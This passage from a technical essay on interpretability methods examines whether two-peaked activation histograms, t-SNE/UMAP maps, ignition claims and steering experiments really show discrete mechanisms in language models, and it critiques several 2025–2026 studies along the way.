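because 2p − 1 equals tanh(y/2). Peaks and dips occur where the rate is zero, so where tanh(y/2) = y/s². One solution is always y = 0, or p = 0.5. The left side has a slope of 1/2 there and flattens on both sides, while the right side is a straight line with a slope of 1/s². If s² is at most 2, the line is at least as steep and the two meet only at 0, which is the single peak. If s² is above 2, they meet at two more points. These are peaks, and 0.5 becomes the bottom of a dip. *Unit-log-symmetric models* (2022), which studies a wider family of distributions between 0 and 1, derives the same boundary, a standard deviation of √2, for the member of that family based on the normal curve.

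If the standard deviation of the logits is 2, the probabilities peak at about 0.02 and 0.98, and the density at 0.5 is about half as high as at the peaks. If the standard deviation is 1, there is one peak, but doubling all the probe's weights would produce two. Doubling the weights doesn't change the AUC or which prompts score above 0.5. The number of peaks can therefore depend on how strongly the training procedure penalizes large weights. A researcher who has saved only the probabilities can recover the logits with ln(p/(1 − p)) and plot a histogram of them to see whether the second peak was there before the conversion.

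### Peaks built into the activation function

Some activation functions also collect values at fixed points, whatever the network has learned. If a ReLU's inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of its outputs are exactly zero and the rest form a hump that peaks at 1, so the histogram has two peaks although the inputs had only one.

GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, multiplies its input x by Φ(x). Its minimum output is about −0.17, at an input of −0.75. The function is flat there, so inputs near −0.75 give nearly the same output. For a standard normal input, about 13% of outputs lie within 0.01 of the minimum.

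The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1. Apart from a change of scale, it is the S-shaped curve from the previous calculation applied to twice the input. Normally distributed inputs centred on 0 therefore produce outputs with two peaks when their standard deviation exceeds 1/√2, or about 0.71. Many tanh neurons in an untrained network with random weights could meet that condition.

A histogram of the neuron's pre-activation values shows where the two peaks arise. If it has one peak, the activation function created the two peaks in the output. Later layers still receive this two-peaked output, but it is not evidence that training sorted the inputs into two groups.

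### Maps drawn by t-SNE and UMAP

Papers often show activations as a two-dimensional map drawn by t-SNE or UMAP, methods that try to keep neighbouring points together. These maps can show tight, widely separated clusters even when the distances between the original activations hardly differ. A silhouette score, d or AUC computed on the map therefore measures separation in the map rather than in the activations.

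Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that a t-SNE map with a silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0. The reason lies in how t-SNE measures neighbourhoods. For each point, it gives every other point at distance r the weight

e^(−r²/(2σ²)),

where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and divides by the sum of all the weights. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies each weight by e^(−C/(2σ²)). The sum changes by the same factor, so the factor cancels and the possible maps stay the same.

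The silhouette score does change. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart, so the score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance makes the distances 10.05 and 10.44, and the score falls to 0.04. Adding 10,000 instead lowers it to 0.0004. The construction needs at most one dimension fewer than the number of points, so it fits easily for 200 prompts in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

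Noise in thousands of dimensions has a similar effect, because it adds a large and nearly equal amount to every squared distance. The t-SNE map then depends on the small differences that remain, whether they reflect real groups or chance. Bergam and colleagues show that every map t-SNE can produce can come from a dataset whose squared distances are all within 1% of each other. These datasets are specially constructed, so the proof doesn't establish how often ordinary activations produce false clusters. t-SNE can also hide real clusters. Adding a single point at the average of two high-dimensional clusters made them merge on the map.

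UMAP tends to make clusters look even tighter. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) attributes this to UMAP's stronger attraction between neighbours. *Quantifying Local and Global Fidelity of Nonlinear Embeddings* (2026) increased the attraction in t-SNE and found that clusters tightened while their layout hardly changed. How tight a cluster looks on such a map therefore depends partly on the software's settings. In tests on images of digits and clothing, *EmbedOR* (2025) found that UMAP also tends to place some points far apart on the map when they are close together in the data.

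*Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) compared clusterings of a radio receiver network's activations with and without UMAP. With UMAP, the clustering algorithm found 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Without UMAP, it found 139, some of which corresponded to especially weak or strong signals. The paper's tentative explanation is that UMAP split continuous regions.

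A map is still useful for suggesting groups to investigate. The simplest check is to compute the silhouette score on the original activations, along with d and the dip statistic for a projection of held-out inputs. Another check is to draw a map of activations simulated from a single normal distribution with the same covariance and number of points. If that map shows similar islands, the islands in the original map are not evidence of clusters.

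## Do two peaks show that the mechanism is discrete?

Two peaks don't show that a mechanism is discrete, even if they appear on new inputs and survive the checks for confounders. A smooth response can also produce two peaks, so they don't establish that the activations come from two states. Inferring a switch also requires assuming that the network settles into one of those states on every input, and that it then treats all inputs within a state alike. A switch can also produce a single peak, so a single peak doesn't rule one out.

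### Slopes and switches

Suppose raters score prompts for harmfulness, and the scores follow a normal curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The activation along some direction is a smooth function of the score:

activation = 1/(1 + e^(−k(score − 5))).

A curve of this shape rises from 10% to 90% of its range over 4.39/k units. With k = 1.1, it reaches 10% at a score of 3 and 90% at a score of 7. The histogram of activations then has peaks at about 0.01 and 0.99, and the density halfway between them is a third as high as at the peaks. Yet 68% of the prompts score between 3 and 7, where the activation rises steadily with harmfulness.

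The √2 rule from the previous section implies that normally distributed inputs centred on the middle of the climb produce two peaks when their standard deviation is more than 0.32 times the width of the climb. Here that threshold is 1.3, so prompts with a standard deviation of 1 would produce a single peak in the same network. The number of peaks depends on how steep the response is relative to the spread of the inputs, so we can't infer the steepness from the number of peaks alone.

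A true switch in place of the curve would give 0 below a score of 5 and 1 above it. A projection usually also picks up unrelated properties of the prompts, such as their topic. If these add normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, the two states are only 1.67 standard deviations apart and the histogram has one peak. Averaging four rewordings of each prompt would halve independent noise and make both peaks visible, provided that all four stay on the same side of the threshold.

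Plotting activation against score distinguishes these two cases better than a histogram, because the average activation rises gradually in the first case and jumps at a score of 5 in the second.

Most transformers can't contain a perfect switch. Their layers compute continuous functions (hard routing between expert subnetworks is an exception), so a small enough change to the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the first layer, always makes only a small change to the activations. A switch in a transformer is therefore a steep rise in activation over a range that is narrow compared with the differences between inputs, with nearly flat stretches on either side. How closely a mechanism resembles a perfect switch depends on how narrow the rise is and how flat the stretches are.

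### Two peaks in cell biology

Cell biologists have faced the same problem with protein levels. A cell is bistable if two different protein levels are stable under the same conditions. Protein levels across a population can have two peaks even when the cells aren't bistable. *Bistability versus Bimodal Distributions in Gene Regulatory Processes from Population Balance* (Shu, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual reasoning that bistability produces two peaks because some cells are in an "off" state and others in an "on" state.

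*Genetic Toggle Switch in the Absence of Cooperative Binding* (2015) cites the standard experimental example, from To and Maheshri (2010). They built a feedback loop in yeast in which a protein activates its own gene. Equations that leave out random fluctuations predict a single stable protein level for this loop, but the levels measured across cells had two peaks. The peaks depended on random fluctuations in a protein that the cells break down quickly.

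Two peaks can also arise when each cell responds gradually. In *Emergence of bimodal cell population responses*, Birtwistle, Rauch and colleagues (2012) stimulated cells with a growth factor and measured the response of ERK, a signalling protein. The responses had two peaks, which biologists usually take as a sign of bistability or a very steep response. They could explain the peaks with a model in which every cell responds gradually, but at different doses because the cells contain different amounts of the proteins involved.

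The condition for two peaks is much the same as for the prompts. Biologists often describe a cell's response to a dose x as

response = xᴴ/(Kᴴ + xᴴ),

where K is the dose that gives half the full response and H, the Hill coefficient, sets the steepness. On a logarithmic dose scale, this is the same S-shaped curve as before, with steepness H. Suppose ln K varies normally between cells with standard deviation σ. A dose equal to the median K then gives two peaks if Hσ is above √2. With H = 2 and σ = 1, two peaks appear at doses between about 0.6 and 1.7 times the median K, and a single peak appears at all other doses.

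*Dynamic hydrogen peroxide levels reveal a rate-dependent sensitivity in B-cell lymphoma signaling* tested this kind of prediction on three signalling proteins. It used the steepness of each protein's response and the spread of thresholds between cells to predict which doses would give two peaks, and the measurements matched the predictions. The protein with the largest spread of thresholds had a shallow response, so its distribution was usually a broad hump that shifted with the dose.

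The ERK case described by Birtwistle and colleagues is the closer parallel to a language model, because its two peaks can arise from differences between cells alone, and prompts differ from one another in much the same way. The yeast peaks depend on randomness inside each cell, which a language model's activations lack.

Biologists also have a test that doesn't rely on the histogram. As *Observation and Control of Gene Expression Noise* explains, a cell with one steady state returns to it after a temporary disturbance, even if its response is very steep. A bistable cell can instead remain in the other state. The closest equivalent in a transformer is to change an activation at one layer and see whether later layers restore it.

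### Ignition in language models

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors and a shared workspace of limited capacity, which makes selected information available to all of them. In the neuronal version of the theory, information enters the workspace either fully or not at all, and neuroscientists call this sudden entry ignition. In 2026, researchers began to debate whether language models show ignition.

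*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) reports a similar workspace, called the J-space, in Anthropic's models. It consists of directions that each correspond to a word the model could go on to say. It behaves like a workspace only in the intermediate layers, from about layer 38.

To look for ignition, they gave a model inputs that lay partway between two countries. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, they replaced the embedding of the country's name with the mixture

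(1 − α) × embedding of country B + α × embedding of country A.

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised α from 0 to 1 in each. At every layer, they measured how far the activation had moved along the line from its value for pure B to its value for pure A. This "projection share" is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A by construction.

In the early layers, the share rises roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, it stays near 0 or 1 and switches abruptly between them at some value of α. Gurnee and colleagues measured the width of the transition as the change in α needed to take the share from 10% to 90%. This width falls steeply between about layers 21 and 42. It is consistently somewhat smaller for the part of the activation along the two countries' J-space directions than for the part outside the J-space.

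They also plotted histograms of the shares for all sentences, using, for each pair of countries, the value of α at which the model was most undecided on average. In the early layers, the shares cluster around 0.5. About halfway through the network, the shares within the J-space have two peaks, while many outside it are still near 0.5. By the middle of the workspace layers, the shares have two peaks both inside and outside the J-space.

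The widths are better evidence of a sharp response than the histograms are. Van Rooyen notes in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* that the threshold value of α differs between sentences even for the same pair of countries. So at a shared value of α, some sentences are past their threshold and others are not, as with Birtwistle's cells. If thresholds are normally distributed across sentences, two peaks appear once their standard deviation exceeds about a third of the width of the climb. Each width comes from a single sentence, so differences between sentences can't produce it.

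Many layers can act together as the switch. If each of 20 layers makes the climb 15% steeper at its midpoint, the climb ends up 16 times as steep. Each layer would push intermediate values a little further towards 0 or 1, so they would settle gradually into one of two states. The fall in width over about 20 layers is consistent with this.

Even so, a sharp choice between two countries isn't quite ignition. The theory concerns whether weak information enters the workspace at all, whereas here one of the two countries enters even when the input is as ambiguous as possible. The sharpening also occurs outside the J-space and begins well before layer 38. And because ordinary text never gives the model a mixture of two country names, the model may treat the mixed embedding as a distorted version of the nearest familiar one. That would be a discrete mechanism for recognising words rather than for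 access to a workspace.

### The test that Dehaene and Naccache propose

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, wrote in their commentary on the Anthropic paper that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They propose presenting a stimulus at graded strengths, such as an image at different contrasts. If the model shows ignition, J-space activations should switch on at a threshold, while activations in earlier layers rise steadily with contrast. They also propose the test mentioned in the first section, which keeps the stimulus exactly at the threshold and looks for two peaks across runs.

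After seeing the results for mixed countries, they added a note that the later layers quickly move to an all-or-none representation of one possibility, but they kept their verdict that ignition needs further demonstration.

The threshold part of their test depends on noise. Neurons respond a little differently each time, so the same faint stimulus can enter awareness on one trial but not the next. A language model has no such noise, because its weights are fixed and the same text produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. Chatbots give varied answers only because the software picks each next token at random after the model has computed its activations. Running one image at the threshold a thousand times would therefore give essentially the same value each time.

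An experimenter can add noise, but the noise may then determine the result. If the noise varies the strength of the stimulus, the histogram follows from the response curve. It has two peaks if the noise is wide compared with the range over which the curve climbs, and one if the noise is narrow. The threshold part of the test then adds nothing to the graded part. Other kinds of variation, such as different surrounding sentences, can be informative, but they bring back the problem of differing thresholds.

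The lack of noise also has an advantage, because it lets an experimenter measure a response curve as finely as the precision of the model's arithmetic allows. Suppose a sentence gives a share of 0.05 at α = 0.4 and 0.95 at α = 0.6. The experimenter tries α = 0.5, keeps the half of the interval that contains the climb, and repeats. After ten steps, the interval is about 0.0002 wide. If the share still jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 within it, the climb is extremely narrow. A smooth climb would have produced intermediate values much earlier.

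A discrete mechanism must also treat inputs within a state alike, which a share near 1 doesn't show. The later layers' activations at α = 0.7 and α = 1 may give the same share but differ along other directions. To test this, one could train a probe to predict α from the whole residual stream, using only inputs on one side of the threshold. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the later layers still encode the dose, even though the share seems not to.

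### The Ignition Index

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, measures ignition by how abruptly information becomes readable from one layer to the next. The study covers 12 models. For each one, it trains a linear probe at every layer to read a property of a sentence, such as whether it is grammatical, and fits an S-shaped curve to the probes' accuracy:

accuracy at layer ℓ = low + (high − low)/(1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀))).

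Here ℓ₀ is the middle of the climb and β, the Ignition Index, is its steepness. Rahbar repeats this at six signal strengths, masking a larger share of the words at lower strengths.

The index averages 113.1 for real labels and 11.8 for shuffled ones, from which Rahbar reasonably concludes that it captures real linguistic structure. But shuffled labels keep the probes near chance at every layer, so there is no climb in accuracy to measure. The comparison shows that the probes learned something from the real labels, but it doesn't show that the layers come to represent it abruptly.

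The index also can't show that activations take one of two states, because accuracy is an average over many inputs. Suppose the gap between two normally distributed groups grows from 0 to 1.9 standard deviations between one layer and the next. The best accuracy with one cutoff then jumps from 50% to 83%, but the activations have a single peak at both layers. Averaging can also hide abrupt switches, because the index would be low if every sentence switched at a different layer.

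Ignition is also a claim about stimulus strength, but the index measures steepness across layers at a fixed strength. Rahbar treats depth as a stand-in for processing time and acknowledges that the match is imperfect. The prediction that stronger signals would give steeper curves failed, and several models had their highest index values at low or intermediate strengths.

Most of the reported β values are too high to tell apart with measurements only at whole layers. Rahbar's definition counts depth in layers, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/β layers, or 0.04 layers for a β of 113.1. If the middle of the climb lies halfway between two layers, a β of 10 puts accuracy at 0.7% of the climb at one layer and 99.3% at the next. Raising β to 113 or 300 would barely change the accuracy at either layer.

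Elsewhere the paper describes depth as a fraction of the whole network. On that scale, a β of 113.1 corresponds to 3.9% of the depth, which is about half a layer in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small and 2.5 layers in a 64-layer model. The highest β that can be resolved is then roughly ten times the number of layers, or 120 for GPT-2 Small. A climb that takes three layers would have a β about five times higher in the 64-layer model than in GPT-2 Small. Comparing β between models therefore requires knowing which scale the fits used.

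Nearly a quarter of the fits (116 of 504) reached the cap of 300. According to Rahbar, this happened mostly at the lowest signal strengths, where accuracy is close to chance and the fit breaks down, and sometimes where the climb was very abrupt. At the lowest strength, masking removes every content word, leaving the probe almost no information. Each model's average index still includes that strength.

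These problems weaken the paper's main comparison. The index averages 130.0 for ordinary transformers and 68.7 for Mamba, which has no attention. Rahbar takes this gap as evidence that attention broadcasts information as a workspace would. Leaving out the capped fits lowers the averages to 77.2 and 36.4 but preserves the gap. However, the two Mamba models have values of 111.5 and 78.9, both above the 68.7 average, so the figures must come from different sets of fits. The same table also marks Gemma 2 9B as having a nearly linear profile, although its index of 183.6 is among the highest.

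### A two-state test carried over from the brain

A dose design can test for two states more directly by measuring many responses at each dose and comparing statistical models of their distribution. Sergent and colleagues did this with brain recordings from 20 people who heard a vowel at different volumes in noise. Van Rooyen adapted the test for Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model, and then used simulated data to measure how often the test gives wrong results.

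In the adapted test, the dose is the number of clues about an unnamed concept. If the concept is a penguin, for example, one clue might be that it can't fly. Each text has eight slots, of which 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 contain clues and the rest contain fillers, which are statements about other concepts. The texts use six different frames, with four random selections of clues and fillers for each frame and dose. That gives 6 × 7 × 4 = 168 texts per concept, or 10,752 for 64 concepts. The variation among these texts takes the place of the variation among repeated trials in a brain experiment.

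A linear probe at one layer reduces each text to a single number. Its training data contain only the two extremes, texts with zero or eight clues. Van Rooyen didn't test whether projecting activations onto a direction learned from these extremes can itself create or hide two states.

Two kinds of model then compete to describe these numbers:

- In the graded model, the numbers at each dose follow one normal curve, whose average rises along an S-shaped curve as the dose increases.
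- In the two-state model, each text is in a low or a high state. The probability of the high state rises along an S-shaped curve, and the average within the high state can rise too.

The test fits the graded and two-state models to some of the concepts and scores them on the others. If the graded model gives a held-out text's activation a probability density of 0.30 and the two-state model gives it 0.33, the two-state model gains ln(0.33/0.30) = 0.095 nats. The test averages these gains over all held-out texts. Rescaling the activations changes both densities by the same factor, so the gain doesn't depend on their units. If the 95% interval for the average gain lies entirely above zero, the test selects the two-state model.

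Van Rooyen simulated 12,000 datasets from graded models, 1,000 at each of 12 settings. Using the two models from the brain study unchanged, the test wrongly reported two states in 989 datasets, the figure mentioned earlier. Of these, 651 came from the setting where concepts differed most in their thresholds. The test never gave the correct answer there, and the other 349 results were inconclusive. Another 337 came from the setting where concepts differed most in the spread of their responses. The test made no errors at any setting where the concepts behaved alike. Since van Rooyen chose the settings, 989 in 12,000 isn't a general error rate.

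Differences in threshold between concepts distort the comparison between the original models, as they do in cells. At a dose of three clues, a concept with a threshold of one clue is near its maximum, while one with a threshold of five is still low. The graded model from the brain study uses one threshold for all concepts, so the two-state model fits this mixture of high and low activations better.

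The adapted procedure allows each concept its own threshold or spread, so it can compare texts about the same concept. Texts with the same concept and dose should give similar numbers if concepts merely differ, but should split into low and high numbers near the threshold if there really are two states. This version reported two states in none of the 12,000 graded datasets and in 599 of the 600 two-state datasets.

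Van Rooyen also applied existing methods to the same data, using the dip test and BIC at doses of two, three and four clues.

| Method | Graded datasets called two-state (of 12,000) | Two-state datasets detected (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted procedure | 0 | 599 |
| Dip test | 0 | 18 |
| BIC, two normal curves against one | 5,577 | 412 |

The dip test never misclassified a graded dataset as two-state, but it missed 97% of the two-state datasets, probably because the states overlapped too much to form separate peaks. BIC misclassified 46% of the graded datasets as two-state. Steepness didn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of data either. Van Rooyen fitted an S-shaped curve like Rahbar's to the average response at each dose. Its median steepness ranged from 0.68 to 1.67 for the graded settings and from 1.36 to 1.61 for the two-state ones, so a steepness of 1.5 could come from either.

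The adapted procedure isn't ready for real data, because its intervals were too narrow at six of the 12 graded settings. A 95% interval should contain the procedure's own long-run average about 95% of the time. The intervals did so 78 to 89% of the time at five of these settings and only 22% at the sixth. This caused no false claims in the simulations because every interval lay clearly below zero, but it could if the intervals were closer to zero. The test was also relatively easy, since the procedure's models had generated all the graded data. A graded process of some other form could still lead to a false claim.

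The evidence from the brain is also weaker than the phrase "all or nothing" suggests. When van Rooyen repeated the analysis of the vowel experiment, the two-state model's advantage in the period that favoured it most was about 0.003 nats per trial, and it predicted better for 12 to 14 of the 20 people. In a second analysis, which let the timing and strength of responses vary between trials in both models, the advantage was 0.0046 nats, with a 95% interval from −0.0003 to 0.0094. That analysis had failed some of its checks on simulated data, so van Rooyen reports the result only as a description. The two states in the models fitted to these recordings were only 1.2 to 1.5 noise standard deviations apart, so even if they are real, they would form a single peak. A dip test on the recordings found no second peak.

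No confirmatory data from a language model exist for this test. Van Rooyen has run the procedure on real activations only as a technical trial, with 16 concepts at layer 41 of Qwen. The graded model predicted better by 0.116 nats per text (interval 0.093 to 0.137). Van Rooyen doesn't count this as evidence against ignition, because the trial used a preliminary set of texts and the simulations had established the detection rate for 64 concepts, not 16.

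## Does the network use the separation it displays?

A direction can separate two groups perfectly even if moving activations along it barely changes the network's output. Cohen's d and AUC describe how the groups' activations differ, but the effect on the output depends on what later layers compute from those activations. Researchers test for this effect with interventions, in which they change an activation during a forward pass and record the resulting output.

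Suppose s is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and n is normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. One number in the residual stream is s + 5n and another is n. The best probe subtracts five times the second number from the first, which leaves s and gives an AUC of 1. The group averages differ only in the first number, which has a d of 2/5 = 0.4 and an AUC of 0.61.

If later layers read only the first number, a push of length 1 along the difference of averages changes the value they read by 1, and a push of the same length along the probe's direction, (1, −5)/√26, changes it by 0.2. If later layers compute the same combination as the probe, a push of length 1 along the probe's direction changes the result by 5.1, and one along the difference of averages changes it by 1. So we can't tell from AUC which direction will have more effect.

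Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions in three language models, ranging from a probe-like direction to the difference of averages. They scaled the push along each direction so that every push changed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. The best detectors had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. But for truthfulness, the best detector shifted the models' preference for true answers 21 to 64% as much as the difference of averages did. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect.

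Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why many directions have little effect. A small push changes the probability of a concept's words by roughly the product of three factors:

- capacity, which is how much the push changes the model's output scores at all
- responsiveness, which is how easily the probability of the concept's words can change in this context
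- alignment, which is how well the change in scores favours those words over others

In the four models tested, the median effective dimension of this sensitivity was 23 to 47, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. The sensitive directions also varied between contexts. A direction that lies mostly outside the sensitive ones can have a Cohen's d of 5 but almost no effect.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) found a similar gap for a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

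### Removal, substitution and small steps

In the first section's example, the harm direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Harmful prompts average 4.8 along it and harmless ones average −0.2. A new prompt with activation (2, 5, 1) projects to 2.0. Removal subtracts 2.0 times the direction, which leaves (0.8, 5, −0.6). Substitution replaces the projection with one from the other group, such as −0.2, which gives (0.68, 5, −0.76). Steering adds multiples of the direction, so an experimenter can move the activation in small steps.

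Removing the direction sets every prompt's projection to zero, which is close to the harmless average, so every prompt looks harmless along this direction. Setting the projection to the midpoint, 2.3, would be a fairer test of whether the network depends on the information. If removal has no effect, the network may not use the direction, or it may hold the same information elsewhere.

Removal and substitution each compare only two positions, which isn't enough to tell a switch from a gradual response. To do that, we can move a harmless prompt from −0.2 to 4.8 in ten equal steps and measure the output after each one. If the output switches at 2.5, all of the change happens at the sixth step. If the response is linear, each step produces a tenth of the change.

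In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) formalize the idea of a switch by calling a set of directions "behaviorally binary" if only the signs of the projections affect the output. If zero is placed at the threshold, doubling a projection would then leave the output unchanged, but reversing its sign could change it.

Several things can distort the shape of the response:

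- **Probabilities.** As with a probe's outputs, converting log-odds to probabilities can make a gradual response look like a switch. If ten equal steps raise the log-odds of refusal from −5 to 5, the middle four produce about three quarters of the rise in probability.
- **Generated text.** If the software always picks the most probable token, the text changes abruptly when one token overtakes another, even if their scores change gradually.
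- **Averaging.** As earlier sections noted, an average over prompts can hide sharp thresholds.
- **Very strong pushes.** Most language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it. Push an activation of length 100 by 300 at a right angle, and the pushed direction already accounts for 95% of the length. Stronger pushes then change little, so the response flattens whether or not there is a switch.

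Steering can also appear to have no effect because the output is already at its minimum or maximum. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) steered along a direction from which a probe could read the truth perfectly. In one trained model, the rate of truthful answers in the tested condition was zero before steering and stayed at zero at all four small steering strengths, with 1,000 trials at each. This rules out an increase of more than 0.3 percentage points, but the test could not have detected a decrease because the rate was already zero.

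### Activations the network never produces

An intervention may create an activation that no real input would produce, so the network's response may reveal little about how the network normally works. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping learned sets of directions between inputs.

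They also constructed a small network in which this matters. It has three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if any of them is active. Natural inputs from class A activate either the first or the second unit. Adding the difference of averages to one of the class B inputs changes the decision to A, but only by activating the third unit, which natural inputs never activate.

Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the changed activation back onto the region spanned by natural class A activations. In the example, the decision then no longer changes. But the projected point is the average of the two natural class A activations, and the network doesn't assign that average to class A. An average of natural activations can therefore be unnatural too.

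This is a particular problem for testing a switch. If natural activations form two well-separated clusters, the steps between them pass through activations that real inputs rarely produce. The flat parts are easier to test, because each cluster has some natural spread and we can move an activation within it. Inputs of intermediate strength, like those in the previous section, are a useful check on steering across the jump.

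Moving activations outside their natural range doesn't always matter, because later layers may not respond to the unnatural part of the change. But a change that doesn't affect the output in one context may affect it in another, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the activations moved and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

### Steering the output language

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) used Cohen's d to choose a direction and then tested it with interventions. For each layer of seven models, Srivastav computed 150 principal components from translated sentence pairs and kept the one with the largest d between two languages. With at least 10,000 pairs, choosing the best of 150 noise components would give a d of only about 0.04, so selection by chance is not a concern. The steering tests also used a different collection of sentences.

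At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese raised the share of Chinese characters in the output to 99.4%, while a push of the same length in a random direction raised it to 2.7%. Both pushes were five times the natural gap between the languages. A smaller push also worked at layer 20, where moving Spanish activations by exactly the natural gap made the output entirely Chinese, with little repetition.

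A random direction is a fairly weak control. Shafran and Geva found that differences of averages had 90% more capacity than random directions, so these differences change the output more in general. Matching side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker do, gives a stricter comparison. Another possible control is a direction perpendicular to the chosen one. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered along a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers, and accuracy on unseen questions differed by 9.1 percentage points between the two ends of the dose range. With a random or perpendicular direction, accuracy changed by less than 1 point.

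Removing the language axis had less effect than steering along it. Without intervention, 89% of the characters in Qwen's replies to the Chinese prompts were Chinese. Removing the axis in the early and middle layers hardly changed this share, but removing it at the last layer lowered it to 17.6%. Srivastav interprets the drop as a fallback to English and doesn't claim that the axis is necessary. The model probably represents language along other directions too.

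Steering Qwen towards Chinese also damaged its output. On 200 school science questions, accuracy fell from 92% to 80.5% with moderate steering, mostly because some replies lacked a valid final answer. With strong steering, every reply contained Chinese but none had a valid answer. The presence of Chinese characters alone is therefore a poor measure of whether steering worked.

The study shows that the axis can control the output language, but it doesn't show that the axis works as a switch. Srivastav steered at every token, and a model that has begun a reply in Chinese tends to continue in Chinese. The share of Chinese characters can therefore jump even if each push raises the log-odds of a first Chinese token only slightly. Plotting those log-odds against the dose would better test whether the axis is a switch.

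### Does separation predict successful steering?

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions with Llama 2-7B-Chat. Braun measured separation with d′, whose definition in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) matches Cohen's d with an unweighted average of the two variances. Question sets with a higher d′ along the difference of averages had larger steering effects and fewer prompts that steering moved in the wrong direction.

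Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found the same pattern in six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = Δ² / (T₁ + T₂),

where Δ is the distance between the group averages and T₁ and T₂ are the groups' total variances. This is half the square of the separation S from *The Concept Allocation Zone*, so in high dimensions it ranks datasets in nearly the same order as the silhouette score does.

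The correlation between SNR and steering success ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models, so SNR accounts for 48% to 67% of the variance in steering success. Part of this correlation may come from how success is measured. Bhattarai and Alhanai define success as the slope of a line relating the model's preference for the target answer to the steering multiplier. If each unit of the multiplier adds the full difference between the averages, as is standard, datasets with a larger difference are also steered more strongly.

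Estimation error may explain another part of the link between separation and steering success. In artificial data with a known true direction, the difference of averages matched that direction more closely when SNR was higher (rank correlation 0.91). Low separation may therefore mean that noise has tilted the estimated direction away from the true one. Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that their results are correlational and that a third factor could drive both separation and steering success.

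*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship across 50 behaviours between the size of the activation difference and the quality of steering. The study did not divide the difference by the spread, and it evaluated generated text rather than the scores of answer options. The results are therefore compatible, but a predictor that works for multiple-choice answers may not work for free text.

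Some researchers now use separation to choose steering settings. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) computes d′ from the same activations that define the steering direction, which requires no extra forward passes. As an earlier section showed, reusing activations this way inflates d, especially for small datasets, so held-out activations would give a fairer comparison. None of these correlations is evidence for a switch either, because the slope of a straight line can't show whether the response was gradual or abrupt.

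### Swapping activations between two instructions

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested substitution in two models. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, instructing the model once to find the correct option and once to find the incorrect ones. They ended each prompt with an untrained marker token, which gave them a fixed place to read and replace activations. They used Cohen's d on 50 calibration questions to find the layers where the marker's activations differed most between the two instructions, then swapped those activations between the two versions of each question.

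The swap raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points across the eight combinations of model, question set and instruction, and the answers to the two versions of a question agreed more often. Replacing the activations with zeros or random values disrupted the replies much more, while swapping the last ordinary token's activations had little effect.

The accuracies don't fit a simple transfer of the instruction from one prompt to the other. On Chinese medical questions, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 77.1% when looking for the correct option and 74.4% when eliminating incorrect ones. If the swapped activation carried the instruction, the first accuracy should have fallen towards 74.4% after the swap, but it rose to 80.3%. In all four combinations of model and question set, both accuracies after the swap were higher than both accuracies before it. The swap may instead combine information from two readings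 of the question. Swapping activations between two wordings of the same instruction would help test this.

StateSwap also doesn't test the direction that separates the instructions, because it replaces the marker's whole activation. Replacing only the projection along that direction would test it. Swapping the whole activation does ensure that each inserted activation comes from a real prompt, although the surrounding tokens come from a different one. Gao and colleagues found that more than 95% of replies failed when they moved the marker to other positions in the prompt, so the result depends heavily on the set-up.

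### A binary switch in GPT-2 Small?

Balogh's claim of binary routing in GPT-2 Small concerns the MLP in layer 11, which contains the layer's 3,072 neurons. A linear function approximates the MLP's output well for only some tokens. Balogh argues that seven neurons fire when this approximation is good enough, and that an eighth, the "exception handler", fires when it isn't.

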